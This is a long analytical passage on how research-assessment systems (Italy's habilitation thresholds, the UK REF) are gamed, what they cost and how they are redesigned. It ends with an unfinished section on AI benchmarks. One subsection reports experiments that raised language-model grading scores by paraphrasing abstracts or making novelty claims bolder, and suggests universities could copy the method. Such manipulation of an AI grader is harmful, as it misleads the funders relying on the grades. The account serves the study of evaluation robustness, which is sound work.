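### Individual and institutional stakes

Citation-based funding did not always have this effect. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citations to evaluate their universities, yet their self-citation trends looked normal. Baccini and Petrovich think the crucial difference is how directly the reward affects a researcher's own career and pay.

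The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a university earns €10 million from 50,000 citations to its papers. Six more citations are worth about €1,200 to the university, and the author may receive none of it. For the Italian candidate in the earlier example, the same six citations decide whether promotion is possible. A threshold strengthens the incentive to game the measure, as it did for British departments near a grade boundary.

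The 50-country evidence for this idea is weaker than the arithmetic. Baccini and Petrovich identified twelve unusual countries first and then looked for policies that could explain them. They did not search the other 38 as thoroughly, so some of those may have rewarded individuals without a visible effect. In China the narrow rate fell despite the universities' cash bonuses, perhaps because these depended on the journal and not on citations to the researcher's own work. But Romania, one of the twelve, also paid according to the journal. A fair test would classify every country's rewards before looking at its citations.

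A formula for rewarding institutions can also end up being applied to individual researchers. Australian universities applied the national publication formula to their own departments and staff. The government controls only how it rewards universities, so a university could do the same with a citation formula.

### Leaving out self-citations

The obvious remedy is to stop counting self-citations, as D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommended to ANVUR. This is easy to do with databases and would remove the candidate's six references in the example.

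Abramo and colleagues oppose removing all self-citations because most are legitimate. If a professor used to cite ten of their own works and now cites eleven, this would discard ten good references to exclude one doubtful one. Specialists who build on their own earlier results would lose the most. Abramo and colleagues would rather have editors and referees reject irrelevant references, although referees have little reason to check whether a plausible reference was necessary.

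Self-citation rates also depend on how self-citation is defined. Many databases count a self-citation whenever the citing and cited papers share any author. This gave one Italian researcher a self-citation rate of 92% for 2017. A manual check found that the researcher's own rate was under 25%, and that a prolific co-author had made most of the other citations counted. An agency that used the database figure would have penalised the researcher for the co-author's citations.

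Removing self-citations doesn't stop researchers from forming clubs to cite one another. It makes these clubs more useful to their members, because citations from friends still count. Other people buy citations. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi created a Google Scholar profile for an invented scientist and bought 50 citations for $300.

### Journals, highly cited lists and affiliations

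Companies that own citation data can also penalise manipulation. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, publishes journals' impact factors and withholds them from journals that cite themselves excessively or exchange citations suspiciously with a few others. In 2013 the database's previous owner, Thomson Reuters, suspended four Brazilian journals whose articles had cited one another heavily. Brazil's government graded postgraduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals they published in, which put local journals at a disadvantage. Some editors had responded by arranging for their journals to cite one another.

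Clarivate withheld impact factors from 33 journals in 2020, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Over those five years the number of journals with an impact factor grew from about 12,000 to about 22,000, so the share it penalised fell from roughly 0.3% to 0.1%. That share also depends on how hard Clarivate looks for manipulation and where it sets the limits, so the drop does not mean manipulation fell by two-thirds.

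Clarivate also publishes an annual list of several thousand Highly Cited Researchers, who have written several papers among the 1% most cited in their field and year. It excluded about 550 candidates in 2022, more than 1,000 in 2023 and more than 2,000 in 2024 for reasons such as extreme self-citation and unusual citation patterns. The totals don't show whether more people were manipulating their citations or Clarivate was getting better at catching them. Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list in 2023, because mathematicians cite so little that a small group can push a paper into the top 1%, and restored it with a revised method in 2025.

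The Shanghai ranking bases a fifth of a university's score on how many researchers it has on the list, so a university can rise by persuading someone on the list to name it as their employer. In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering foreign scientists about $72,000 a year to work there for a few weeks and list it as an extra affiliation, an arrangement similar to the British one-day-a-week contracts.

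A penalty seems to have discouraged researchers from naming Saudi institutions as their main employer, at least briefly. In 2023 the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended one of its most cited chemists for 13 years without pay for working with institutions in Saudi Arabia and Russia while holding a full-time post. Newspapers then investigated similar arrangements. The number of people on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers who named a Saudi institution as their main employer rose to 109 in 2022 and fell to 76 in 2023. Clarivate's exclusions of researchers for other reasons may account for part of the fall. A university can still pay a researcher to list it as a secondary affiliation, which gets it credit for the papers in rankings that count publications.

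### Italy abandons the habilitation

Italy has now decided to end the habilitation procedure that created the incentive, though not mainly because of citations. Parliament gave final approval in July 2026, according to Il Post's *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo* (2026). The government said that too many people had qualified for too few posts and had come to see the habilitation as a right to a job. It also hoped to reduce nepotism. Critics, including 144 scientific societies, expect more nepotism, because universities will have more power to design a competition for a candidate they have already chosen.

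Under the new law, *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), candidates declare that they meet minimum requirements, and the hiring committee checks their declarations. For most professorships, four of the committee's five members come from other universities and are drawn by lot. The minister sets the requirements by decree, on ANVUR's proposal, and the old rules apply until the decree is issued. The requirements must take account of teaching, funded projects and minimum indicators of the "quantity, continuity and distribution over time" of a candidate's publications.

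The law neither requires nor forbids a citation threshold. If the minister leaves citations out, the six references in the example will no longer help anyone qualify, but a candidate will still gain by publishing more papers and spacing them evenly. The minister must update the requirements after two years and can then change them at most once every five years, so candidates will have plenty of time to learn them.

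Abolishing the thresholds may also let more unproductive academics become professors. In an earlier study, Abramo and D'Angelo found that far fewer did so after the habilitation began. Self-citation had inflated the scores, but the thresholds still kept out people who had published almost nothing.

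## The cost of peer review and the attempts to replace it

Checking Italy's citation thresholds by computer costs almost nothing, whereas Britain now spends hundreds of millions of pounds on each round of peer review. Most of that money pays for universities' preparations and very little for the judging, so cheaper judging would save little.

### What each round cost

Technopolis estimated the cost of the last two rounds for the funding bodies. *Why did the 2014 REF cost three times as much* (Sayer, 2015) breaks down the figures for 2014, and UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* gives those for 2021.

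| | 2008 | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities' preparations | £66m | £212m | £430m |
| Panel members' time | not given | £19m | £24m |
| Funding bodies | £12m | £14m | £17m |
| Total | not given | £246m | £471m |

An earlier review had estimated universities' costs for 2008 at £47 million. Technopolis thought this was too low and raised it to £66 million. The comparable figure for 2014 is £212 million, not the £246 million total. Even without the £55 million spent on impact, preparations for 2014 cost £157 million, more than twice as much as in 2008.

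The grading itself is cheap, partly because panels read quickly. The 934 academic assessors in 2014 spent an average of 533 hours each, at a cost of £19 million, or about £38 an hour. Sayer calculates that this left 2.6 hours for each output, before subtracting time for meetings and case studies. After that subtraction, if two people read each output, each had less than an hour, which Sayer considers too little to judge a book.

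Estimates of universities' costs doubled from £212 million in 2014 to £430 million in 2021, but UKRI puts the rise at around 50% and warns that a change of method makes direct comparison difficult. Universities also submitted 46% more people, so on UKRI's figure the cost per researcher hardly changed. The whole exercise cost 3% to 4% of the money it distributed, compared with around 12% for project grants, where many applicants write proposals that are not funded.

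### The cost of choosing what to submit

Universities spent £46 million in central offices and £111 million in departments preparing for the 2014 assessment, excluding work on impact. Technopolis estimated that 45% of the time went on outputs, mainly on reviewing and negotiating which people and publications to submit. If spending was proportional to time, the work on outputs cost about £71 million, a third of all preparation spending including impact.

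Part of that paid for mock REFs, or rehearsals for the real exercise. Some universities ran two or three, and the last led straight into the real submission. Technopolis called mock REFs a significant cost but gave no separate figure.

The £71 million is therefore an upper estimate of what universities spent on selecting staff and outputs strategically. The rules asked for four outputs per person, so even a university with no interest in its score had to choose among a productive researcher's papers. But it would have had no reason to run three practice rounds of the panel's assessment.

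The line between the REF and normal work is also unclear. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014 cost almost £250 million* reports that universities struggled to separate the two, so the £212 million may include work they would have done anyway. Sayer thinks the figure is too low, because Technopolis told research managers to leave out "business as usual", and much of that work, such as having a research director in every department, exists in Britain because of the assessments. American universities, which face no national exercise, do much less of it.

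Sayer blames the rise in costs since 2008 on the funding formula. Once HEFCE stopped paying for 2\* work, universities had a reason to find and remove every 2\* paper, and they held mock REFs to do it. The explanation is plausible, but there is no comparable breakdown for 2008, so nobody can say how much the cost of selection rose. The 2008 total was also a revision of someone else's estimate.

Selection remained expensive under the all-staff rule. Times Higher Education reported that departments spent £284 million in 2021, mostly on the time senior academics took to identify researchers and outputs or choose work to submit for impact. For 2029 the funding bodies hope to save nearly £100 million by taking staff numbers from existing records, simplifying the submission of outputs and asking for fewer case studies, none of which changes how work is graded.

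### The Treasury's formula

The most serious attempt to get rid of the panels came from the Treasury. In 2006 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, proposed replacing the next exercise with metrics if most universities agreed. *Review of the Research Excellence Framework* (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018) describes the Treasury's main evidence, a correlation of 0.98 between universities' QR funding and their income from the research councils, which award project grants. To the Treasury, this suggested that the government could base QR funding on research council income and avoid the work of panel review.

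Much of such a correlation comes from differences in university size, as in Kelly's later comparison of grants and staff numbers. Suppose four universities have QR grants of £100 million, £50 million, £10 million and £2 million, and a new formula changes these to £104 million, £45 million, £12 million and £1 million. The correlation between the old and new grants is 0.997, but the smallest university has lost half its grant. Bekhradnia showed that the Treasury's idea would cause large percentage changes in grants.

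Bekhradnia also argued that a metrics system would influence behaviour and cost "very much more". If each research council grant brought in extra quality-related (QR) funding, academics would have had a stronger reason to enter grant competitions, which are expensive. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that the formula might reward expensive research over good research, since projects that need costly equipment bring in more grant income.

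After a consultation the government retreated, promising to use metrics only where they were robust enough. HEFCE then tested citations as an alternative.

### The 2009 pilot

HEFCE's *Report on the pilot exercise to develop bibliometric indicators* (2009) covers 22 institutions and 35 subjects, all of them subjects in which citation databases included at least 40% of the outputs. That condition excluded most of the humanities from the start. The pilot analysed papers from 2001 to 2006 and gave each a normalised score:

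s = c ÷ e

where c is the paper's citations and e is the average for papers of the same type, field and year. A paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 4 scores 3. HEFCE then worked out, for instance, what share of a department's papers scored above 2 or above 4.

It tried three ways of deciding which papers to count.

| Papers counted | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| All those with the university's address | Needs no data from universities in principle | Does not link papers to staff or departments |
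| All those by staff submitted in 2008 | Links papers to people | Takes a great deal of work to compile |
| The six most cited by each of those staff | Closest to the 2008 results | Brings selection back |

The first method looked like the cheap alternative the Treasury wanted, but universities said they would still want to check the list of papers because their funding would depend on it. Some also had trouble telling apart researchers with the same name. Universities thought the third method best reflected quality, and HEFCE's advisers agreed that citation data should cover selected papers. The advisers expected universities to select the papers themselves, which was already the largest expense in the existing system.

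HEFCE concluded that citation data could inform expert review but were not robust enough to replace it or to use in a formula. It had left self-citations in the counts because it could not find a rigorous way to define them. From 2014, some panels received citation data alongside the papers.

### The Metric Tide

The 2014 round allowed a much better test, because HEFCE could still link each paper to its own grade. HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015), a statistical supplement to an independent review chaired by James Wilsdon, compares the grades of 149,670 outputs with 15 indicators. Across all subjects and years, the highest correlation with the grades was 0.34, for a measure of the journal's standing. The correlation was 0.25 for citation counts and 0.09 for tweets.

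The correlation with citations was higher for older papers, because they had had more time to be cited. It was 0.38 for papers from 2008 but only 0.15 for those from 2013. It varied even more between subjects.

| Subject | Correlation of citations with grades, 2008 papers | Outputs HEFCE could match to indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.68 | 99% |
| Physics | 0.61 | 99% |
| Economics | 0.33 | 91% |
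| Mathematics | 0.29 | 93% |
| History | 0.15 | 37% |
| Sociology | 0.13 | 73% |
| Classics | −0.11 | 17% |

HEFCE also tried to identify the 4\* papers from 2008 by picking those with at least 41 citations. About half of the papers picked were 4\*, and this method missed about half of all the 4\* papers. Picking at random would have been right 24% of the time. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgement but not replace it.

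Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, objected that the review had tested metrics on single papers, although the REF funds universities. Errors about single papers partly cancel out when averaged. If the errors are independent, the error in an average of 100 papers is a tenth of the error for one. Earlier studies of whole departments had mostly found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between metrics and peer review in subjects that suited citation analysis.

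Traag and Waltman also pointed out that peer review is uncertain, so a second panel would not reproduce the first one's results exactly. They modelled this uncertainty and found that in physics, clinical medicine and public health, citations agreed with the panels about as well as a second panel would. The statistical case against metrics is therefore weak in these three subjects. But some panels had citation data in 2014, so part of the agreement may have come from their using it.

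### Agreement before and after money

Traag and Waltman deliberately set aside the question of incentives, but it matters more than the exact correlation. All these studies measured citations when British universities earned nothing directly from them. Traag and Waltman estimate that a 4\* publication brought in about £10,000 a year in 2017–18. If citations had decided which papers counted as 4\*, getting a paper enough citations to qualify would have been worth that much.

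A simple model shows what could happen. Let a department's citation score be the sum of its true quality, luck, and whatever it gains by gaming, with the three unrelated to one another. The correlation between the score and quality is then

ρ = σ_q ÷ √(σ_q² + σ_l² + σ_g²)

where the σ terms measure how much departments differ in quality, luck and gaming. Before citations carry money, σ_g is close to zero. Suppose ρ is 0.70. If departments then come to differ as much in gaming as they do in quality, ρ falls to 0.57. It falls further if weaker departments game harder because they have more to gain.

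If every department gamed equally, σ_g would stay at zero and the ranking would not change, though everyone would have wasted the effort. But the Italian professors who still needed to pass a threshold increased their self-citation the most. Averaging over many papers cancels independent errors, but it does not remove this problem, because a policy of citing colleagues raises a whole department's scores together.

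HEFCE similarly noted that separating genuine tweets from publicity by authors and universities would take a lot of work, if it was possible at all. An agreement study can therefore rule out a bad indicator, but it cannot establish that a good indicator will remain good over time.

### Language models as graders

Language models can apply the panels' own criteria even to a new paper that nobody has cited yet. The funding bodies had already commissioned a study of artificial intelligence after REF 2021 (listed in Jisc's *Evaluating research assessment*). For that study, a University of Wolverhampton team led by Mike Thelwall used provisional grades for about 85,000 articles to train software that predicted grades mainly from bibliometric data. The software chose the right one of three grade bands 72% of the time in the subject where it was most accurate, but in the arts and humanities it did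 little better than always guessing the most common grade.

The funding bodies have since destroyed the grades of individual papers, which makes language models harder to test as graders. As *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains, researchers instead use the average grade of the department that submitted the paper. If half of a department's papers were 4\* and half 2\*, every paper counts as a 3. This averaging tends to make a good grader look worse than it is, but it could also make a model look better than it is if the model merely recognised the kind of research that strong departments do.

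In a typical test, researchers give the model the REF's guidance for assessors, about a page and a half long, with small changes such as a new opening sentence (*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes the procedure). They then give it only a paper's title and abstract, and the resulting scores agree better with expert judgement than scores based on the full text. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) notes that the model's exact grades are usually wrong because they cluster around one value, so researchers check whether it puts papers in the right order.

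Accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Thelwall and Abdallah Yaghi asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to grade up to 200 articles in each of the 34 REF subjects. The correlation between its grades and departments' average REF scores ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, except in clinical medicine, where it was −0.12. Citations had agreed with the panels best in clinical medicine, so one substitute for peer review may work poorly in a subject where another works well.

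The same model did well on universities' statements about their research environment. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, found that its scores correlated with the panels' grades at above 0.7 in 14 subjects and between 0.6 and 0.7 in 13 more. They still doubted that this was close enough for a model to take over the task. Today's best models are much stronger and might do better, but a model that reads only a paper's abstract cannot check whether its claims are true.

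### Writing for the model

An abstract's writing style may affect the grade a model gives it. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) measured the style of abstracts from REF 2021 and compared its correlation with ChatGPT's scores and with an expert's. These are the results for sentence length in samples of 500 papers per subject.

| Subject | ChatGPT | Expert |
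|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Allied health | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Public health | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Psychology | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Agriculture | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Biology | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The expert was Thelwall, who graded papers from all six subjects, so the grades aren't specialist judgements. But the pattern was similar when the study used departments' average REF grades for nearly 40,000 papers.

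A second study, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), searched 99,245 abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt". ChatGPT scored abstracts containing one about 0.1 points higher on the four-point scale in each of the four main panels. This small difference could move a paper past many others when most scores are close to 3. Papers with these phrases may have been more original, so the comparison does not prove that the phrases raised the scores.

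Experiments that change only the wording test this, and Kousha and Thelwall summarise several from 2026. In the most direct, Kaneko used software to paraphrase only the abstracts of 640 manuscripts that conferences had not accepted, with the scores from a model's reviews as feedback. Scores from three models rose, even though the models read the full papers and the rest of the text was unchanged. In another, M. Li and colleagues rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. The bolder versions generally scored higher and the cautious ones lower, though the effect varied between models.

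These papers came mostly from machine learning, and the models reviewed them as conference submissions, so the effect could be larger or smaller under REF criteria. A university could easily copy the method, though. It cannot ask the 2029 history panel to grade a draft, but if it knew which model the funder used, it could run hundreds of versions of an abstract through that model. Authors would have to do this before publication, so other researchers would read abstracts written for the model.

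The REF's final rules for this round leave the grading to people. A 2022 metrics review for the funding bodies had also advised against an exercise based only on metrics.

A free and perfectly accurate model would have saved only the £24 million cost of panel members' time in 2021, about 5% of the total. To save much more, the funder would have to let the model grade everything a university published, so that nobody had to choose which work to submit. The 2009 pilot suggests that universities would still spend money checking the list of publications, and they would also have a reason to pay for polishing every abstract on it.

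### Whether assessment improved research

The funder could avoid nearly all of these costs by leaving each university's share of the money unchanged. In the short run, this would have changed grants modestly. Arnold and colleagues calculate that universities' gains and losses added up to 8.6% of QR funding in 2015–16, the first year after REF 2014. The case for spending so much more therefore depends largely on whether the competition makes research better.

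British research was losing citation impact at the time of the first assessment exercise in 1986, and the trend reversed after the second in 1989. Arnold and colleagues think the assessments probably played a part, but they found no solid statistical evidence for this. Research also improved in other countries with performance-based funding, but it was usually improving anyway.

To get round this problem for REF 2014, Banal-Estanol and colleagues based their comparison of British and American universities on a technique called synthetic control. In general form, the estimated effect is

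effect = Y − Σ wⱼYⱼ

where Y is the British result after the change and Yⱼ is the result at American university j. The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and the researchers choose them so that the American blend matches the British record before the change. Suppose a British university published 100 papers a year and two American ones published 80 and 120. An equal blend of the two matches it. If the Americans later publish 90 and 130, the blend predicts 110 for the British university. If it actually publishes 125, the estimated effect is 15 papers.

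The gains in quantity and quality were statistically significant, but the change in output per author was not. The effects differed more between universities than between disciplines, and Banal-Estanol and colleagues suggest that the REF may have concentrated excellent research in elite institutions. They found no sign that academics had moved from economics to business topics, a shift some people had feared.

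This is better evidence than a rising trend, but it covers only economics and business. It also measures the extra effect of REF 2014 in a country that had already assessed research for more than twenty years, so it can't show what the system as a whole has achieved. The comparison with America doesn't separate the effect of REF 2014 from the effects of other British changes at the time. In 2012, for example, English universities began charging fees of up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the old limit, which gave popular subjects such as business more money for hiring.

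Without a gain per author, much of the increase may have come from hiring, which can simply move research from one country to another. Even a one-day-a-week contract can raise British output without anyone writing more, provided the papers list the British address.

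## How often the rules were rewritten

The British funding bodies have changed the rules for every round since 1986, which gave them eight chances to stop universities from gaming the exercise. Even so, some of the best-known tactics lasted for decades.

### Nine rounds

The table draws mainly on the history in *Building on Success and Learning from Experience*, which runs up to 2014.

| Round | Years since last | Main change | What it answered |
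|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | | Ratings for each subject | Unexplained grants |
| 1989 | 3 | A common five-point scale | Panels that worked in different ways |
| 1992 | 3 | Universities choose which staff to submit | The entry of former polytechnics, which had many teaching staff |
| 1996 | 4 | Four publications per person and no totals | Rewards for quantity |
| 2001 | 5 | Allowances for special circumstances, shared credit for researchers who moved | Unequal opportunities, poaching |
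| 2008 | 7 | A quality profile instead of one grade | Cliff edges and game playing |
| 2014 | 6 | Impact case studies | Pressure to show public benefit |
| 2021 | 7 | All research staff count | Leaving people out |
| 2029 | 8 | Staff numbers averaged over two years, "substantive link" for outputs | Late hiring |

Rounds have been 5.4 years apart on average, but the first four intervals average 3.75 years and the last four average 7. Stern suggested that the exercise had become more complex and that the funding bodies were taking longer to evaluate each round. His review recommended an interval of five to seven years, but the interval before the next round will be longer.

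Five of the eight redesigns were at least partly a response to gaming. The other three, in 1989, 1992 and 2014, had different aims, but each created new opportunities for gaming. In 1989, departments were asked for their total publications, and each received one grade on the new scale. The 1992 rules let universities leave people out, and the 2014 rules introduced the case-study thresholds.

### Weights, rules and models

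The funder can change how much money a result earns without changing how universities compete for it. England's funding council changed the funding rates for the starred levels four times between 2010 and 2015. The weights of the assessment's three parts change less often.

| | Outputs | Impact | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| 2021 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 2029, as proposed in 2023 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
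| 2029, final | 55% | 25% | 20% |

New weights change how much institutions gain from a tactic, but institutions can still use it. Only a rule change, such as the requirement to count all research staff, can remove the tactic, and those changes have had to wait for the next assessment round.

Britain has never replaced the underlying model, in which panels of academics judge the work. The most serious attempt, the Treasury's plan to switch to metrics, failed.

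### From loophole to repair

The next table shows how long each loophole lasted, from the first round that allowed it to the round that closed or mostly closed it.

| Loophole | Opened | Repaired | Years | Rounds affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for total publications | 1989 | 1996 | 7 | 2 |
| One grade for a whole department | 1989 | 2008 | 19 | 4 |
| Leaving staff out | 1992 | 2021 | 29 | 5 |
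| Credit for a late hire's old papers | 1992 | 2029 | 37 | 6 |
| Case-study thresholds | 2014 | Not yet | 15 by 2029 | 3 |

The four repaired loopholes lasted an average of 23 years, or about four rounds. The average falls to 21 years if the repair for late hires dates from 2021, when the funding bodies let both employers claim a paper and the surge in hiring disappeared. How often the rules were rewritten is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a particular problem gets fixed. Bunching below the case-study thresholds survived the 2021 redesign because the funding bodies moved most of the thresholds but kept the steps.

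These averages probably overstate the usual delay, because long-lived loopholes are studied the most. The funding bodies dealt with some smaller problems faster. For example, universities hired many people on one-day-a-week contracts before the 2014 round, and by the next round they had to show that these people had a real connection to the department.

Most of the delay came before an official review proposed a remedy that worked. Universities had been leaving staff out for 24 years when Stern recommended counting everyone in 2016, and the rule took effect in the next round. Roberts proposed the quality profile about five years before it was used in the 2008 exercise. His reform was also meant to discourage universities from leaving staff out, but it didn't, and the funding bodies took another two rounds to try something stronger.

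### Rewriting and abolition abroad

Other governments have been readier to abolish their systems.

| System | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's publication count | 1995–2017 | Abolished |
| Australia's research grades (ERA) | 2010–2023 | Abolished |
| Norway's publication points | 2004–2025 | Abolished |
| Denmark's publication points | 2009–2021 | Abolished |
| Italy's habilitation thresholds | 2012–2026 | Abolished, but in use until a decree replaces them |
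| Czech points for all results | Until 2017 | Replaced by panels and bibliometric profiles |
| Poland's ministerial journal list | Since 2019 | Still in force |

The first five lasted about 16 years on average. Arnold and colleagues note that systems based on metrics can run every year, while peer review is too expensive and complex for that. The rules of an annual system can still go unchanged for years. Norway calculated its points every year but took 11 years to change how it divided credit between authors. Australia's government proposed dropping its publication count in 1999 but did not do so until 2017.

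Frequent changes do not guarantee better rules. The Czech government revised its points almost every year and still had to replace the system. Poland's minister changed the journal list several times, and the 2021 changes gave some institutions higher scores for the same papers.

### Why redesign is slow

An assessment of past research can't easily adopt new rules at short notice. REF 2029 covers outputs from January 2021 to December 2028, and 73% of that period had passed when the final rules came out. If the funding bodies had changed the rules radically then, they would have judged work by rules that did not exist when it was done. Stern thought universities needed four years' notice to respond properly, because they plan research and teaching that far ahead.

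New rules also cost money to learn. Technopolis studied the cost of the 2021 round and, according to UKRI, recommended keeping the rules as continuous as possible and issuing guidance on time. For 2029 the funding bodies kept the existing definition of a researcher so that universities could update their old procedures instead of writing new ones, but this also left universities in control of who counts as one. Wonkhe's *The government did say it wanted less spent not more* quotes a government commitment to make the next exercise "significantly and measurably less bureaucratic". Simpler rules can reduce bureaucracy in the long run, but universities first have to spend time learning them.

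The universities being assessed also have a say in the redesign. The funding bodies had planned to give impact a weight of 25% in 2014 but cut it to 20% after hearing from them and others. Australia's vice-chancellors helped keep the publication count in 1999. Consultation is more than lobbying, because universities understand the practical problems better than anyone. But it also means that people who gain from a loophole can oppose its repair, as can people with better reasons. When Stern asked for evidence, universities gave moderate support to restricting portability, which lets academics who change jobs take their papers with them. Individual academics gave no support, and those who change jobs have an obvious interest in keeping portability.

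### The making of REF 2029

The UK higher education funding bodies began reviewing the REF in May 2021, before that year's results were out. They published their first decisions in *Research Excellence Framework 2028* in June 2023. They planned to take submissions in late 2027 and to replace the environment element with "people, culture and environment", worth 25% of the score. Research culture means the behaviour, values and norms of the people involved in research. The funding bodies wanted to reward universities for treating these people well, not only for what they published.

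Under the plan, written statements would also have made up at least a tenth of the outputs element and a fifth of the impact element. At least 35% of the total score would therefore have come from statements and data about the university or department, more than the headline weights indicate and up from 15% in 2021.

In December 2023 the funding bodies postponed the results by a year, to December 2029. REF 2029's *Initial decisions next steps December 2023* (2023) explains that universities needed more time to prepare their staff data, end the link between submissions and individual staff, and rewrite their codes of practice. The funding bodies also promised to review the 25% weight once they had more evidence.

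As the dispute over culture continued, leaders of Russell Group universities thought that reducing the weight of outputs would damage the exercise's credibility. Anton Muscatelli, then head of the University of Glasgow, doubted that anyone could meaningfully score research culture and suggested making a good research environment a condition of funding instead. On 4 September 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, announced a three-month pause, telling vice-chancellors, "You don't want this to be more complicated than it has to be" (Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance hits pause on Research Excellence Framework* (2025)). The pause delayed the guidance but not the exercise, according to REF 2029 (2025).

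By then 40 institutions had tested the culture element in a pilot. Times Higher Education reported that the results were believed to have disappointed people in universities. Stroobants and Theunissen (2026), in *In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, argue that the pilot showed culture could be assessed meaningfully. Theunissen is not a neutral judge of this, because he or she works for Vitae, which helped lead the project to develop the indicators.

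The funding bodies settled the matter on 10 December 2025. They renamed the element "strategy, people and research environment", cut its weight to 20% and raised the weight of outputs to 55% (REF 2029 change log, 2025). They also removed the extra statements from the other two elements. To keep to the timetable, they did not formally consult on the detailed guidance or the panels' criteria (REF 2029).

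The final guidance followed on 11 November 2026, five and a half years after the review began. Redesigning the exercise now takes slightly longer than the average interval between rounds. Universities have two years until the November 2028 deadline, half the time Stern recommended and a year less than the funding bodies originally planned. The rules are still not quite complete, because the audit guidance is planned for spring 2027.

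### What happened to the environment element

Critics of the culture element got its weight reduced, but they did not get a more precise test. In 2023 the funding bodies promised a tightly defined questionnaire with strict word limits. Haldane (2026), in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, points out that universities will instead write 10,000-word statements for the institution and for each unit. They can choose from a long list of evidence, including contract types, success in grant applications, and data on bullying, so a university can build its case around the figures that make it look best.

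The institution's statement will make up 60% of the environment score, or 12% of the total score, in every subject the university enters. A case study in a unit of 16 full-time staff is worth almost as much, but only for that unit. Universities therefore have a strong reason to spend money polishing that one document.

The templates ask universities to report limited progress as well as success, but Stroobants and Theunissen doubt that the panels' definitions of quality clearly reward this. If they are right, a university that admits its mentoring scheme failed and explains what it learned may score no better than one that leaves the scheme out. Universities will write to fit the definitions because the panels use them to grade.

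### Stability or surprise

People who want stable rules mostly worry about planning. A historian may spend six years on a book, and a university may take longer to build up a laboratory. If the rules change halfway through, they may lose money even though they did what the funder had asked. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare one round with the next.

The case for changing the rules more often is that universities learn to exploit stable ones. Nick Hillman, in the collection by Bekhradnia and colleagues, argues that "it is harder to cheat or game a system when the target is moving". Case studies suggest that this depends on when universities find out about the changes. When the funding bodies announced new thresholds in advance, submissions clustered below those instead of the old ones.

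Uncertainty about whether a rule will last can make gaming less attractive. Suppose a trick costs c and brings in g if the rule still applies at the count, but nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that the rule survives, the trick is worth trying only when

p × g > c

If the trick costs £30,000 and could bring in £50,000, it makes money on average only if the rule has more than a 60% chance of surviving. Suppose the university could instead spend the £30,000 on better research, which would earn £50,000 under the present rules and £35,000 under any likely replacement. The research would make a profit under either set of rules, so uncertainty about the rules discourages the trick but not the research.

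The argument is weaker when the honest response also depends on a particular rule. A university that hired people in 2024 to improve its research culture may have counted on the 25% weight. Uncertainty also helps little when everyone can guess the direction of a change. British universities have often submitted without knowing exactly how much funding a 4\* grade would bring, but they have always expected it to bring more than a 3\*.

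In Britain, unannounced rules would also face legal trouble because the courts have pushed panels to explain their criteria. A funder could instead publish the rules and keep only the sample secret. For example, it could announce that it will count staff on a day drawn at random from a two-year period. A researcher employed for one month of the 24 would then have a 1 in 24 chance of being counted. Averaging staff numbers over the same two years, as REF 2029 does, gives that researcher a weight of 1/24. The expected reward is the same, but averaging keeps a university's funding from depending on the draw. The UK higher education funding bodies intend to use staff data from the whole assessment period in later exercises.

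Averaging is harder for outputs, because panels cannot read everything. The funding bodies considered asking universities to list all their outputs, then grading a random sample. This would have removed the reward for choosing the best papers and much of the cost of choosing them. But the funding bodies heard concerns that universities might discourage staff from publishing work likely to score badly, and might struggle to produce complete lists. Some also feared new kinds of gaming, presumably including leaving weak papers off the list.

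### Evidence that would settle the question

The history of the REF can't show whether stable rules or surprise changes work better, because the funding bodies usually change several rules for everyone at once. A trial could vary how much notice universities get. The funder would change the case-study thresholds in every subject, but in a randomly chosen half of subjects it would announce the new thresholds only after the staff count had closed. Universities competing in the same subject would still face the same rules.

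If submissions bunched below the new thresholds only in the subjects that had notice, withholding notice would have prevented bunching in the others. The funder would also need to compare preparation costs and the number of books and other long projects in the two groups, in case the uncertainty did more harm than the bunching. If submissions bunched equally in both groups, universities would have guessed the new thresholds, and there would be little reason to keep them secret.

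REF 2029 allows a weaker test that doesn't require a trial. The first of its two years of staff data began in August 2025, and the funding bodies published the thresholds that December. One threshold is at 40 FTE, where there was none in 2021. If units cluster just below 40 FTE in the second year but not in the first, that would suggest universities needed notice to adjust their numbers. Researchers would have to use the original first-year records, because from spring 2027 universities may change which subject a contract belongs to.

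## How AI evaluations are gamed and how fast they wear out

AI developers have much the same reason as universities to raise their scores, because customers, investors and journalists use those scores to compare models. AI tests also wear out faster than research assessments. Models improve so quickly that a benchmark can become useless within two years even if nobody games it.

### How a benchmark produces a score

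To score a model, a tester runs it on a fixed set of tasks through a harness. This is the software that gives the model each task, controls what it can remember and which tools it can use, and collects its answers. In the simplest case, the score is the share p of n tasks that the model gets right, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

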